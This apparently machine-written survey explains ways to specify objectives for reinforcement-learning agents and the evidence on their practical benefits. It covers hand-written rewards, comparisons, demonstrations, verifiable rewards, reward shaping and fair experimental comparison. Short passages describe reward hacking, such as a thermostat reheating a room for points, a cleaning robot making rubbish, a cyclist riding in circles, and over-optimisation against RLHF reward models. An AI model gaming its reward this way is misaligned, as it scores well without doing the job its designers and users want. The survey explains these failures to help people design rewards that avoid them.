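# Practical benefits of alternative ways to specify the objectives of AI agents

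## Reward functions, their alternatives and what counts as a benefit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers traditionally specify what earns reward with a reward function, a rule, usually written by hand, that gives the agent a number for each step or outcome. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) explains that this approach is attractive because designers need to know only how to rate a solution, not how to solve the problem. Instead of writing a reward function, people can demonstrate the task, compare pairs of attempts, set limits, or describe a good result in plain language.

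The best-known argument for these alternatives is that they are safer, because a hand-written rule tends to leave out things its author cares about, and a capable agent may exploit the gap. Advocates also claim more practical benefits: faster learning, less human work, less tuning and more predictable behaviour. Experiments can check these claims only once each is clearly defined. "Efficient", for example, can refer to several quantities that move in opposite directions.

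### The reinforcement-learning loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is what the agent observes before it acts, here the room temperature, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which produces the next state. The reward is 1 for each step at which the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. At first the policy is essentially random and switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. Over many runs, training adjusts it towards a sensible rule such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise".

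Training does not aim at the next reward but at the return, the sum of rewards over one run. Suppose five successive readings are 65, 67, 69, 71 and 69. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the return is 3. A policy that lets the room hover between 63 and 67 gets a return of 0. Usually later rewards count slightly less, by way of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.9 the five readings give 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 2.2. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the chance events in the environment and in the policy itself. The discount alters the agent's behaviour. Roy gives the rule of thumb that rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly matter, so the horizon is roughly 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and only ten at γ = 0.9.

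Nobody ever tells the agent which action was correct. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists delayed reward as one of the field's characteristic difficulties. In chess, for example, the result arrives only at the end, and the learning algorithm has to work out which moves deserve the credit. Many of the arguments for and against particular forms of reward stem from this difficulty.

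The same vocabulary fits a language model, with some bending. The policy is the model itself, the state is a prompt, and the action is the whole response. In the standard set-up one prompt and one response make a complete run, the reward arrives once for the entire text, and there is no discounting. Lambert lists two further departures that matter in practice. The thermostat starts from a random policy, whereas a language model starts from one that has already learned a great deal from text, so the usual objective includes a penalty for drifting away from that starting point:

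maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL measures how far the probabilities of the trained policy π have moved from those of the starting model π_ref. The other difference is that the reward typically comes from a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Fitting a reward model to human judgements and training a policy against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

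### Seven ways to state an objective

Give the thermostat's owner a second wish, a low heating bill, and the choices become visible. (The details of the household are invented.)

- A hand-written reward puts both wishes into one formula, for instance 1 point for a comfortable step minus 0.3 for a step with the heater on. The 0.3 is a guess at the exchange rate between comfort and money, and the designer usually revises it after seeing what the trained agent does.
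- Demonstrations are records of somebody doing the task, such as a month of the owner's own switching. Training can copy the actions directly, which is behavioural cloning, or an algorithm can infer a reward function that would explain them, which is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).
- With comparisons, the owner looks at the records of two days and picks the better one. An algorithm then fits a reward model to many such choices, or adjusts the policy to them directly.
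- Constraints separate the two wishes: maximise comfort, with no more than six hours of heating a day. The designer states a limit in hours, which has an obvious meaning, in place of a weight, which has none.
- An automatic check is a program that decides whether the result is right. For language models the common checks are unit tests on code and known answers to mathematics problems, and the reward they give is a verifiable reward. A check is still code that somebody wrote, so the border with hand-written reward is blurry; the difference is that it normally tests the finished job and gives no credit for getting closer.
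- Plain-language criteria would be something like "warm when anyone is home, cheap at night". A language model can translate them into reward code or grade behaviour against them. A written list of criteria for grading is a rubric.
- Finally, the agent can treat the objective as uncertain. It holds probabilities over several candidates (an owner who likes 68°F, an owner who likes 72°F) and revises them when the owner overrides the heater. A close relative in Roy's survey is Bayesian IRL, which computes a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain a set of demonstrations.

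Real systems combine these methods. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open training recipe for language models that starts with about a million example responses, continues with about a million preference pairs, and ends with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. It is therefore hard to tell from the finished model's score how much each stage contributed.

### Reward hacking and the task metric

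Any of these signals is a stand-in for what the designer wants, and an agent can score highly on it without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. If the thermostat earned a point whenever the temperature moved closer to 70°F, a policy that repeatedly let the room go cold and reheated it would score higher than one that held the room steady. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a textbook example with the same structure, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting rubbish makes more rubbish to collect. Learned rewards have the same problem. Lambert regards over-optimisation against a reward model as inevitable because the model only approximates human preferences.

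This is a practical nuisance as well as a safety worry, since every hack that somebody notices means another round of redesign and retraining. It also means that agents should be scored on a task metric, the measure of success that the designer cares about, which is kept separate from the reward used in training. For the thermostat, the task metric is hours of comfort and the size of the bill. Two agents with different reward functions cannot be ranked by their returns, because those returns measure different things. In Devidze's experiments, agents train on a redesigned reward, but the learning curves correctly show performance on the original one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) extends the principle to discounting. Where a task has no discount of its own and the designer adds one to help the algorithm, the discount is part of the agent,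 and the reported score should leave it out.

### The claimed benefits

Sample efficiency means how little data a method needs to reach a given performance. The data can be environment steps (single rounds of the loop), demonstrations, or human labels such as comparisons. Each type should be counted separately because there is no fixed rate for converting one into another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward learning and policy learning are separate in RLHF and can run at different times. A method can therefore need few labels but many steps. Comparisons can also depend on whether data is counted in steps or whole runs. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first run and another that happens to reach the goal in 100. By the second run, the first agent may seem to learn much faster, though a count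 of steps might show little difference between them.

Methods differ in how much computing time they need, which for large models is usually measured in GPU hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). A sample-efficient method can still need a lot of computing time. The classic form of IRL, for example, can work from a modest set of demonstrations, but Roy points out that it has to solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem each time it revises its estimate of the reward. As an example of the scale for large models, Lambert puts the reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model.

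Human effort to specify is the number of person-hours spent to get from the start of a project to an objective that works. It includes writing the objective, watching what the agent does, revising, and providing any demonstrations or labels. The number of labels is a poor proxy for this effort because one comparison may take five seconds, or most of an hour if the responses are long and technical.

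Ease of tuning depends on how many settings need tuning and how much results suffer when one is wrong. Hyperparameters are settings of the training procedure chosen before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the policy). Patterson and colleagues observe that recent algorithms have dozens. The weights in a reward function also need tuning, but changing them changes the objective itself. A bad learning rate typically results in a poor return, whereas an agent trained with a bad weight can earn an excellent return and still leave the house cold, a failure that can be detected only with the task metric.

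Predictability can mean that a person can foresee the agent's behaviour from its stated objective, that retraining from scratch reproduces the same behaviour, or that early measurements forecast how a long training run will turn out. Predictability in one sense doesn't guarantee it in the others. For example, a training procedure could produce the same unwanted behaviour every time, even though no one could foresee that behaviour from the stated objective.

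An objective can be reused in a new setting if it still produces the wanted behaviour there without anyone specifying it again. The objective "within 2° of 70°F" works in a different house, provided the agent can retrain there, but a switching schedule copied from a well-insulated flat probably won't work there.

These benefits can conflict. Devidze distinguishes a reward's informativeness (how much it speeds up learning) from its interpretability (how easily a person can understand and debug it), and describes a trade-off between simple rewards and the detailed feedback that efficient learning needs. Reducing the number of environment steps needed for learning may therefore reduce predictability somewhat.

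A second trade-off is between machine time and human time. For example, two versions of a hypothetical robot arm might learn to push a box with the same success rate, one trained on a hand-written reward and the other on comparisons.

| Invented example | Hand-written reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Human labels | 0 | 3,000 |
| Time to write the reward or set up the labelling | 6 hours | 1 hour |
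| Time to give the labels, at 10 seconds each | none | 8 hours 20 minutes |

In the table, comparisons give a fourfold gain in sample efficiency. In a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second, this saves 25 minutes of machine time but requires an extra 3 hours 20 minutes of human attention. On a physical arm that manages 10 steps a second, it saves about 42 hours of robot time, and comparisons look worthwhile. The table may also undercount the steps used for the hand-written reward. If its author went through five versions, each with a full training run, the true count is 10 million steps, which readers can't see in reports that give only the final run.

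### What a fair test needs

A claim of benefit first needs a stated baseline. For most claims here, the baseline is a hand-written reward. Readers need to know who wrote it, how long they spent on it, and whether it gives credit for partial progress, because beating a hastily written reward shows little. Patterson and colleagues give an example using a standard algorithm, DQN, on a simulated moon-landing task. With default settings chosen for a different environment, DQN did far worse than a supposedly new rival, but it did much better once they retuned it for the task, so the first comparison was misleading. They attribute such results to what they call the designer's curse, in which researchers spend far more time on their own method than on its competitor. They suggest putting extra work into the baseline, even at the risk of favouring it slightly.

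Tuning effort should also be equal, and for a statistical reason besides the obvious one. Each setting's measured score contains noise, so the best measured score among many settings overstates the best true score:

E[max_h Ḡ_h] ≥ max_h E[Ḡ_h]

where Ḡ_h is the measured average for setting h. Suppose every setting truly scores 100 and the measurements scatter normally around that with a standard deviation of 10. The best of six will then come out at about 113 on average, and the best of a hundred at about 125, with no real difference between any of them. Patterson and colleagues therefore ask, as a minimum, that each method get the same number of settings. If one method has a single hyperparameter and the other has two, six values of the one should face a grid of three by two. For objectives, it seems reasonable to count revisions of the reward weights or of the written criteria in the same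 budget, since each revision is another draw from the same lottery.

The task metric has to be separate from the training reward, for the reasons above, and the same for every method compared.

Finally, a test needs several random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the initial values in the neural network. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how ten runs of one algorithm with identical hyperparameters, split into two groups of five, can produce average learning curves that look as if they came from two different algorithms. The final score should also use different seeds from those used for tuning. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) calls it unfair to report a new method's results on the seeds used to tune it while the baselines run on fresh ones.

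All of this is practical for small simulated tasks but often not for large language models. Lambert estimates that a single run in recent research on scaling reinforcement learning takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, so running five seeds for each of two methods would take 100,000 to a million. He also warns that published RLHF results are often noisy and hard to reproduce across settings, and advises readers to consult several papers on a question before trusting any one of them.

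## How much work a hand-written reward takes

Designers rarely get a reward function right at the first attempt. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, repeatedly training an agent, watching its behavior and revising the reward. Advocates of the alternatives mostly promise to shorten this loop, so it matters how long the loop takes and how good the resulting rewards are.

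### A four-number reward that goes wrong

Booth and colleagues studied the question in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and at each one it can move a square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and walks back to the water.

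A reward function for this task is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the task metric written as a reward, next to a reward that a study participant submitted.

| State | Task metric as a reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

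The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This is a sensible enough ranking of situations, since a thirsty agent can't eat. But the agent maximises its total reward, and the best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

Rough arithmetic, ignoring the discount, shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on a 4 × 4 grid. Walking there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent then eats for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns nine rewards of 1.0 and one of −0.35, or 8.65. Walking back hungry and thirsty earns −9, and the first drink earns 0.3. The round trip earns 2.65 over 29 steps, or about 0.09 a step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 a step, or 0.17 if it is thirsty on one step in ten. The round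 trip is also a lucky one, because on 61% of outward journeys the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. The task metric gives the lucky trip a score of 10 and staying at the water a score of 0.

### Reward overfitting

A reward can also be correct and still work well only with the training set-up its author happened to use. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data and fails on new data. A reward r₁ is overfit to a set-up D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better on average across a wider range of set-ups D:

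E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁], but E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

M is the task metric, and a set-up is a combination of algorithm, hyperparameters and environment.

To find out how common this is, they drew each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded rewards that plainly favoured endless drinking, which left 5,196. With each reward they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained again, and compared how the rewards ranked on the task metric, totalled over all of training.

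The rankings of the rewards barely agreed when the discount factor or learning rate changed. Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings, from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.11 between the two learning rates. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another in one setting has about a 53.5% chance of beating it in the other.

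The horizon is probably part of the explanation, since at a discount factor of 0.5 it is only about two steps, which makes food across the grid worth almost nothing. Noise probably contributes too, because there were only ten agents per reward. Random error pulls any rank correlation towards zero, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher. The largest gaps remained, though, when Booth and colleagues retested them with 1,000 more trials each. Out of a possible 400,000 steps without hunger, one reward scored somewhere between 87,000 and 102,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99.

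Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained agents on each of 107 rewards written by human experts, using Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The gap narrowed in 30 further trials, as one would expect for a case chosen because it was extreme, but it did not close.

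### Thirty experts with an hour each

The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people tried to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. The participants, mostly PhD students, had all done research with reinforcement learning or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters, and received $40 with a possible $10 bonus. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

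Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and scoring that policy on the task metric. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, even though each reward had only four numbers. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid. The last 18 used an easier 4 × 4 grid, but eight of their rewards still failed.

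The study also found that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfit their reward, counting only those who tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried beat their final one by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, under any of three standard algorithms. That margin is four steps per episode, and testing several rewards under three algorithms gives many chances to reach it. Some of the gaps were much larger. One participant tried a reward that gave DDQN about 28 steps without hunger per episode, then submitted one that gave it about 0.2.

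Most of the invalid rewards seem to have the same cause as the one in the table. As they worked, 83% of participants rated how good each state was, but only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Much of the effort was also unnecessary, because every available algorithm could learn from the task metric itself, with its two zeros and two ones. Yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties, a practice called reward shaping that is usually meant to speed up learning.

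These results show how good a reward people can write in an hour, but since everyone stopped then, we can't tell from them how long it takes to write a good one.

### Published rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers on training simulated or real vehicles by reinforcement learning, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten of these closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they relied largely on correspondence with the researchers.

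All eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their reward also used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for keeping to the centre of the lane or penalising it for changing lanes. These rewards usually encourage good driving but sometimes discourage it, as when a car should move over to avoid an erratic cyclist. One paper acknowledges that its racing agent missed the best line through bends because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

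Knox and colleagues then checked whether each reward favours a car that stays parked over one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, as anyone would. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information to compute both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. For example, the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway therefore gets about 500 points, while a parked car gets none.

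A harder test asks how much risk a reward tolerates. An example in Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gives a car 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If a trip succeeds with probability p, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, so the reward favours driving whenever fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards and converted the answers into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest reward would still favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States would.

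This does not mean that the trained cars drove that badly. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. A mild penalty also has a practical purpose, because an agent that faces a severe one early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Researchers who tune a reward by watching the agent will also notice and remove the worst failures, and the review found no blatant loopholes. However, the tuning only shows that the reward works in the conditions where somebody watched the agent. A team that moved one of these rewards to a new algorithm or a longer training run might have to tune it again.

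Some of the work is deciding how to weigh unlike things, such as fuel, delay and injury, against each other. Knox and colleagues propose pricing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. A few prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues did not build or test such a reward, and somebody would still have to price things like a passenger's fright when the car brakes late.

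### Scoring a reward before training

The parked-car test is cheap because it needs no training, just a few imagined drives and some addition. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this kind of test into a score. A trajectory is the record of one run. A person who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, or says which is better in each of a number of pairs, and the coefficient measures how far the returns under a proposed reward agree:

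TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs for which the person's ranking matches the reward's, and Q is the number for which the two rankings are opposite. X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns that the person did not rank equal, and Y₀ is the number with different returns that the person ranked equal. The measure is a version of Kendall's tau, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

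Suppose the car example had a fourth option, with a 90% chance of a successful trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward would rank it above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. With the coefficient, they also reported less mental effort (1.96 versus 3.19 on a seven-point scale) and took about half as long on average. The time difference was not statistically significant, and it excludes the time needed to rank the trajectories.

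Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. One of the researchers played the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient, which updated after every change. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward, with five seeds, and measured how often the lander touched down on the pad.

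Agents succeeded 63% of the time with rewards from the group that saw the coefficient, and 20% of the time with rewards from the other group (p = 0.042). That result could easily be misleading because the groups were so small. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Five success rates can average 20% with a standard error of 20 points only if one is close to 100% and the rest are close to zero. So only one of the five people who didn't see the coefficient wrote a reward that worked, and a second success would have doubled the group's average. The experiment is decent evidence that the coefficient helps, but it was too small to give a good estimate of how much.

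It is even weaker evidence that the coefficient saves labour. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. They rated the workload about 30% lower with it, but neither measure includes the effort of judging 148 pairs. A team that has those judgements could also use them to fit the weights automatically instead of tuning by hand, as the researchers later did.

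### Designing for one environment at a time

Designers can also keep writing the reward by hand but split up the job. In Hungry Thirsty, many rewards worked when the food was close by but failed when it was far away. Robot designers face the same problem when a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and an algorithm combines them.

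The algorithm treats each written reward as evidence about a single true reward. For any candidate true reward θ, it plans the best behaviour under the reward w_i that the designer wrote for environment i, and then asks how well that behaviour scores under θ. If the score is high compared with what other rewards would have produced, θ becomes more probable:

P(θ | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ P(w_i | θ, environment i)

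P(w_i | θ, environment i) ∝ exp(β · R(best behaviour under w_i ; θ))

R(… ; θ) is the total reward under θ, and β is the designer's assumed competence. Evidence from one room can't determine a weight that makes no difference there, but evidence from another room can. In new environments, the robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution. The formula for the evidence comes from inverse reward design, an earlier method for robots that remain uncertain about their objective.

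Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid-navigation task and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. The participants, recruited online, tuned the reward weights with sliders. Across the two tasks, designing a reward for each environment separately took 51.4% less time on average than designing one for all the environments at once, and led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants had not seen. Regret is the gap in true reward between the robot's plan and the best possible plan.

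The new method both splits the task and applies statistical inference, so the researchers also applied the inference to the single-reward designs. This improved those designs, but separate design still gave significantly lower regret, so the splitting itself seems to help.

The advantage shrank in follow-up experiments on a wider range of grids, to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types the trade-offs were easy anyway, and with all five each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. The main study used five environments, and with three, seven or nine the saving in time was no longer significant, although regret remained lower. This is a problem for robotics, where a designer may have hundreds of training environments and would have to choose a handful.

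Participants also had an easier task than a real designer, because they did not have to decide what the robot should do. The screen showed them the path it should take, and they adjusted the sliders until the robot took it.

### From toy tasks to real projects

The exact percentages from these studies probably don't apply to real projects. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one domain, which had a known task metric, and many real projects lack one. Their participants had an hour and little at stake. An engineering team can spend months on a reward, ask colleagues to review it and discard versions that fail, so far fewer than 53% of finished projects should end up with a reward that doesn't capture the intended task. But a real task has more than four numbers to set, and nobody can check the answer by computing the optimal policy.

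The habits seem to carry over. The researchers working on driving also used trial and error, added shaping and produced rewards that fail simple checks, even though they were specialists publishing in good venues. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) still describes designing a reward by hand as difficult, and covers tasks as varied as setting lockdown rules and choosing insulin doses.

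Overfitting a reward to one algorithm matters less to a team that builds one product with that algorithm, since the reward is good enough until the algorithm changes. It matters a great deal in research comparisons, where a rival method may beat a benchmark's hand-written reward only because that reward was tuned for an older algorithm and doesn't suit the current one.

None of these studies reports how many person-hours it took to write a working reward on a real project. The time required must depend heavily on how long each trial takes. Participants in the Lunar Lander study could make 44 adjustments in one sitting because they saw new returns immediately, without training an agent. If each adjustment had required a day of training, all 44 would have taken more than six weeks, most of it spent waiting.

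## Learning speed: how the form of a reward changes the number of trials

The reward partly determines how long a designer waits for each training run. Two reward functions can have the same best policy, yet an agent may need far more environment steps to find it with one than with the other.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured how much learning speed varies among correct rewards on a small textbook grid, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava and one move in five slips sideways. They generated about 10 million random reward functions, each giving every square a value between −1 and 1. Only 5,000 (0.05%) were correct, meaning that the intended policy was their best policy. The researchers then ran Q-learning with each of the 5,000 for 10,000 steps and counted how often the action the agent rated highest was the intended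 one. The counts differed widely, even though all 5,000 rewards were correct.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward gives feedback only at rare events, such as reaching a goal, while a dense reward gives it at most steps. Sowerby and colleagues compared several rewards on a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at the left end, can move left or right, and must reach the right end.

Suppose the only reward is 1 at the goal. Q-learning's estimates of the return from each action, called Q-values, usually start at zero. Until the agent first reaches the goal, its Q-values for left and right stay equal, so it moves at random. A random walk takes about 3,500 steps on average to cover the 59 moves. When the agent first reaches the goal, basic Q-learning changes only the Q-value of the last move, and the information then spreads back along the chain one state at a time over later runs.

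Now suppose that every step gives a reward of -1 instead. Actions the agent has tried get negative Q-values, while untried actions stay at zero, so the agent favors untried actions and keeps reaching new states. Sowerby and colleagues cite Koenig and Simmons (1993), who found that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but under the step penalty grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The agent also learned much faster with the penalty on the 60-state chain, even though the penalty gives no information about where the goal is.

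Sowerby and colleagues explain such differences with two quantities. The first, the action gap, is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. At the left end of the chain, with a discount factor of 0.95, the goal reward is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. Wasting one step reduces that by 5%, so the action gap is only 0.0024, which errors in the estimates can easily hide. Under the step penalty, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the run, so the gap is 0.0485, twenty times as large. The comparison is meaningful only because the researchers kept all rewards between −1 and 1. Otherwise, a designer could make the gap ten times as large just by multiplying every reward by ten.

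The subjective discount measures how far ahead the agent must look. It is the lowest discount factor γ̃ such that the reward produces the intended policy at every discount factor from γ̃ up to the real one. If it is low, the agent can choose well by considering only the next few rewards. Among the 5,000 random rewards, those with a low subjective discount generally led to faster learning.

The researchers then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to compute rewards with a large action gap and a low subjective discount. On the lava grid, the computed reward produced 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, a gain of less than 6% over the 83,666 produced by the textbook's sensible, hand-written reward.

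The chain offered more room for improvement, but adding feedback didn't always help. In one test, every third state was a subgoal. The agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals when they all had the same value (−0.7, against −1 for an ordinary step), but much faster when their values rose towards the goal. One reward with a separate value for every state also worked well, while another, which was also correct but had an action gap near zero, worked much less well.

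Designers can't use the linear program on an unsolved problem, because it requires the intended policy and the probability of every transition. But they can apply the findings that step penalties help and that rewards should be larger for subgoals closer to the goal.

### Shaping that leaves the task unchanged

Bonuses for progress can also change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

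F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper, illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a line of four positions. Each move along the line gives a reward of −1, the final move to the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, a designer might add a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the line. The designer could instead give the positions potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0, which also adds 3 for each move forward along the line but subtracts 3 for each move back.

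| Return from the far end | Original reward | Bonus of 3 | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |

With the simple bonus, the cyclist gains 1 each time it takes the detour, so the best policy is to go back and forth forever. Klassen cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

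The potentials avoid this because they cancel out. Over a run of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Designers set the potential of end states to zero, and in a run that never ends, discounting shrinks the first term towards zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run starts and not on what the agent does. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

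The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested what should be the ideal potential, the true value of each state, on a 25 × 25 grid. With this potential, the best action in each state earns 0 and any other earns less. Learning was fast when the Q-values started at zero, and steadier when they started 0.01 away from zero. When they started at 1 or −1, the agent hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look good, so the agent has to try them all. If the values start at −1, the first action the agent tries looks good by comparison, and it may stick with a poor one.

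Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except end states. The correction can make ending a run look too good or too bad, which is a problem for tasks where it matters how the run ends.

### Objective or information?

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared an agent that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose Q-values start higher by the potential Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents make identical updates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, as in nearly all standard methods.

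The speed-up therefore comes from the designer's knowledge of which states are promising, which they could supply without changing the reward. A fair test of a new form of objective would give the baseline the same knowledge. Still, shaping can be more convenient, especially when a neural network computes the Q-values and there is no table to fill in.

*Tiered Reward* shows how hard it is to separate the two. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, ask designers only to sort states into levels of desirability. For obstacles, ordinary states and goals, the rewards must satisfy

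r_obstacle < r_ordinary / (1 − γ) < r_goal

If reaching the goal is worth more than wandering through ordinary states forever, and hitting an obstacle is worth less, the best policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy reaches the goal sooner and more often while also doing better at avoiding obstacles. Giving the goal the highest reward and the obstacle the lowest isn't enough. For example, with γ = 0.9, rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary step and 0 for the goal make endless wandering worth −9, which is worse than falling into lava. Of 1,000 random sets of rewards with the right order on the lava grid, 90.5% led to policies that weren't Pareto-optimal.

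With more than three levels, the rule requires penalties that grow roughly exponentially towards the worst level. At γ = 0.9, six levels could have rewards of 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1. Zhou and colleagues tried six levels on a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. There was one level for each number of flags held, from zero to four, and one for the goal. Over 30 seeds, Q-learning was faster with the tiered reward than with a penalty of 1 per step.

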